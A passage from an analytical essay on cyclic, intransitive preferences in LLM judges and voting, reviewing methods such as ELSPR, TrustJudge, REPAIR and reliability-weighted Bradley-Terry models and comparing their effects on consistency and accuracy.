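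In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed cycles from the data used to train a judge. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of answers from 14 models, showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. They then looked for cyclic groups, in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the judgments that conflicted with this ranking. They trained the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

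Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, keep the same judge but use more of the information in its output. When the judge scores a single answer, they average all the scores it might give, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 5, and another a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. They also ask the judge for scores out of 100 instead of 5.

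When comparing two answers, TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. If the judge favours A with 90% probability in one order and B with 55% in the other, the usual method records a tie. The totals are 1.35 for A and 0.65 for B, so TrustJudge picks A.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, train on comparisons that contain no contradictions. Their method, REPAIR, scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and generates new comparisons that follow the ranking in both presentation orders. They tested it on people's comparisons of summaries, after reversing 10% of the labels to simulate noise. REPAIR turned 14,800 comparisons into 30,900, which they used to train Llama 3 8B.

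### Whether fewer cycles mean better judgments

The table compares changes in consistency and accuracy. Each method uses its own measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Inconsistency before | Inconsistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSPR | 64.3% | 50.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| TrustJudge, Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
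| TrustJudge, GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| REPAIR | 8.1% | 4.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |

ELSPR measures inconsistency as the share of answers in cyclic groups, which can make a small fault look large. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one cyclic group. Discarding a random 20% of the training data had little effect on this measure, so it mattered which judgments ELSPR discarded. But discarding them raised agreement with people by only 0.6 points, or about four of the test's roughly 650 questions.

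TrustJudge's figures count sets of five answers that contain at least one violation. Wang, Song and colleagues found that most violations came from ties, and much of the improvement therefore comes from breaking ties rather than removing cycles. Even breaking ties by coin flip should also raise the accuracy score, because the score counts every tie as an error when the reference prefers one answer.

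REPAIR improved consistency without improving agreement with people. Before training, Llama 3 8B had an inconsistency rate of 18.9% and agreed with people 64.3% of the time. Training on the noisy comparisons produced all the gain in agreement and most of the gain in consistency. REPAIR reduced inconsistency further, but it also doubled the data, which may have contributed.

Liu and colleagues also argue that more transitive models work better inside sorting algorithms. Their results for Phi-3-mini support this, since it produced slightly better rankings than GPT-3.5-turbo despite agreeing with people slightly less often on single pairs. But across all five models they tested, agreement with people predicted ranking quality much better than transitivity did. For example, Mistral 7B was the second most transitive model, at 95.1%, but produced the worst rankings.

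There is better evidence that cycles can help identify poor judges. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability value for each judge. The probability that judge k prefers option i to option j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

Here s is an option's score, and a larger σₖ means that the judge's answers depend less on differences in quality. The fit estimates the scores and reliabilities together, without human labels. On summaries rated by people, the estimated reliability of eight small judges had a 90% correlation with how free their judgments were of cycles and a 72% correlation with the quality of their rankings.

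Average win rates had a 45.2% correlation with human ratings. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit raised this to 49.4%, and weighting the judges by reliability raised it to 50.5%. The fit itself is unlikely to explain the first gain, because it should rank options by average win rate when the judges compare every pair equally often. A more likely explanation is that Qian and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders before fitting the model, but apparently not when calculating the average win rates.

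Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the reliability estimate, the combined ranking can keep a bias toward long answers if most of the judges are consistent but share that bias. A tester should therefore check any method for removing cycles against human judgments or questions with known answers.

### When the cycle is a real disagreement

Removing a cycle can be harmful when it comes from people's ballots. In the earlier electorate with a majority cycle, 66% of voters prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. Deleting the weakest majority gives the ranking A, B, C, which doesn't show that 65% of voters prefer C to A.

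Collecting more ballots from the same population won't remove this cycle, and PGED's guarantee doesn't apply because the majority has no true order to recover. A maximal lottery would choose A 38% of the time, B 30% and C 32%, which shows how close the contest is. If the group needs one fixed winner, the reported result should include the majority preference it contradicts.

### Matching the method to the cause

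If the inconsistency comes from sampling noise, the simplest remedy is to repeat the comparisons, starting with the closest pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit combines evidence from all the comparisons, so if A narrowly loses to B by chance, their results against other options can still put them in the right order. PGED's deletions are reasonable if the judges' errors are independent, but several copies of one judge may repeat the same mistake.

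When the order of the options causes the cycle, the tester should average over both orders, because more repeats in one order only measure the biased preference more precisely. If the answer also depends on wording, the tester should either give each wording equal weight or choose the wording that matches how people will use the model and report that the result applies only to that wording.

If a cycle is stable, the winner should be chosen by an explicit rule. In the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, adding the scores instead of counting criteria leaves all three answers tied at 21. If the user decides that accuracy counts double, A gets 30 points, B 28 and C 26. The user has then settled the trade-off openly instead of letting it depend on which judgment was deleted. If the model instead draws on several stable rankings, the user can specify which standard to apply or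 use a lottery to reflect all of them.

When the model has the ballots, an ordinary program can count every majority and find the Condorcet winner without relying on the model's judgment. If the model must choose, the prompt should name the rule, since Du's models applied named rules correctly in small cases. The group should also agree in advance on what happens when there is no Condorcet winner, because anyone who picks the method after seeing the ballots could pick one that favors the winner they want.
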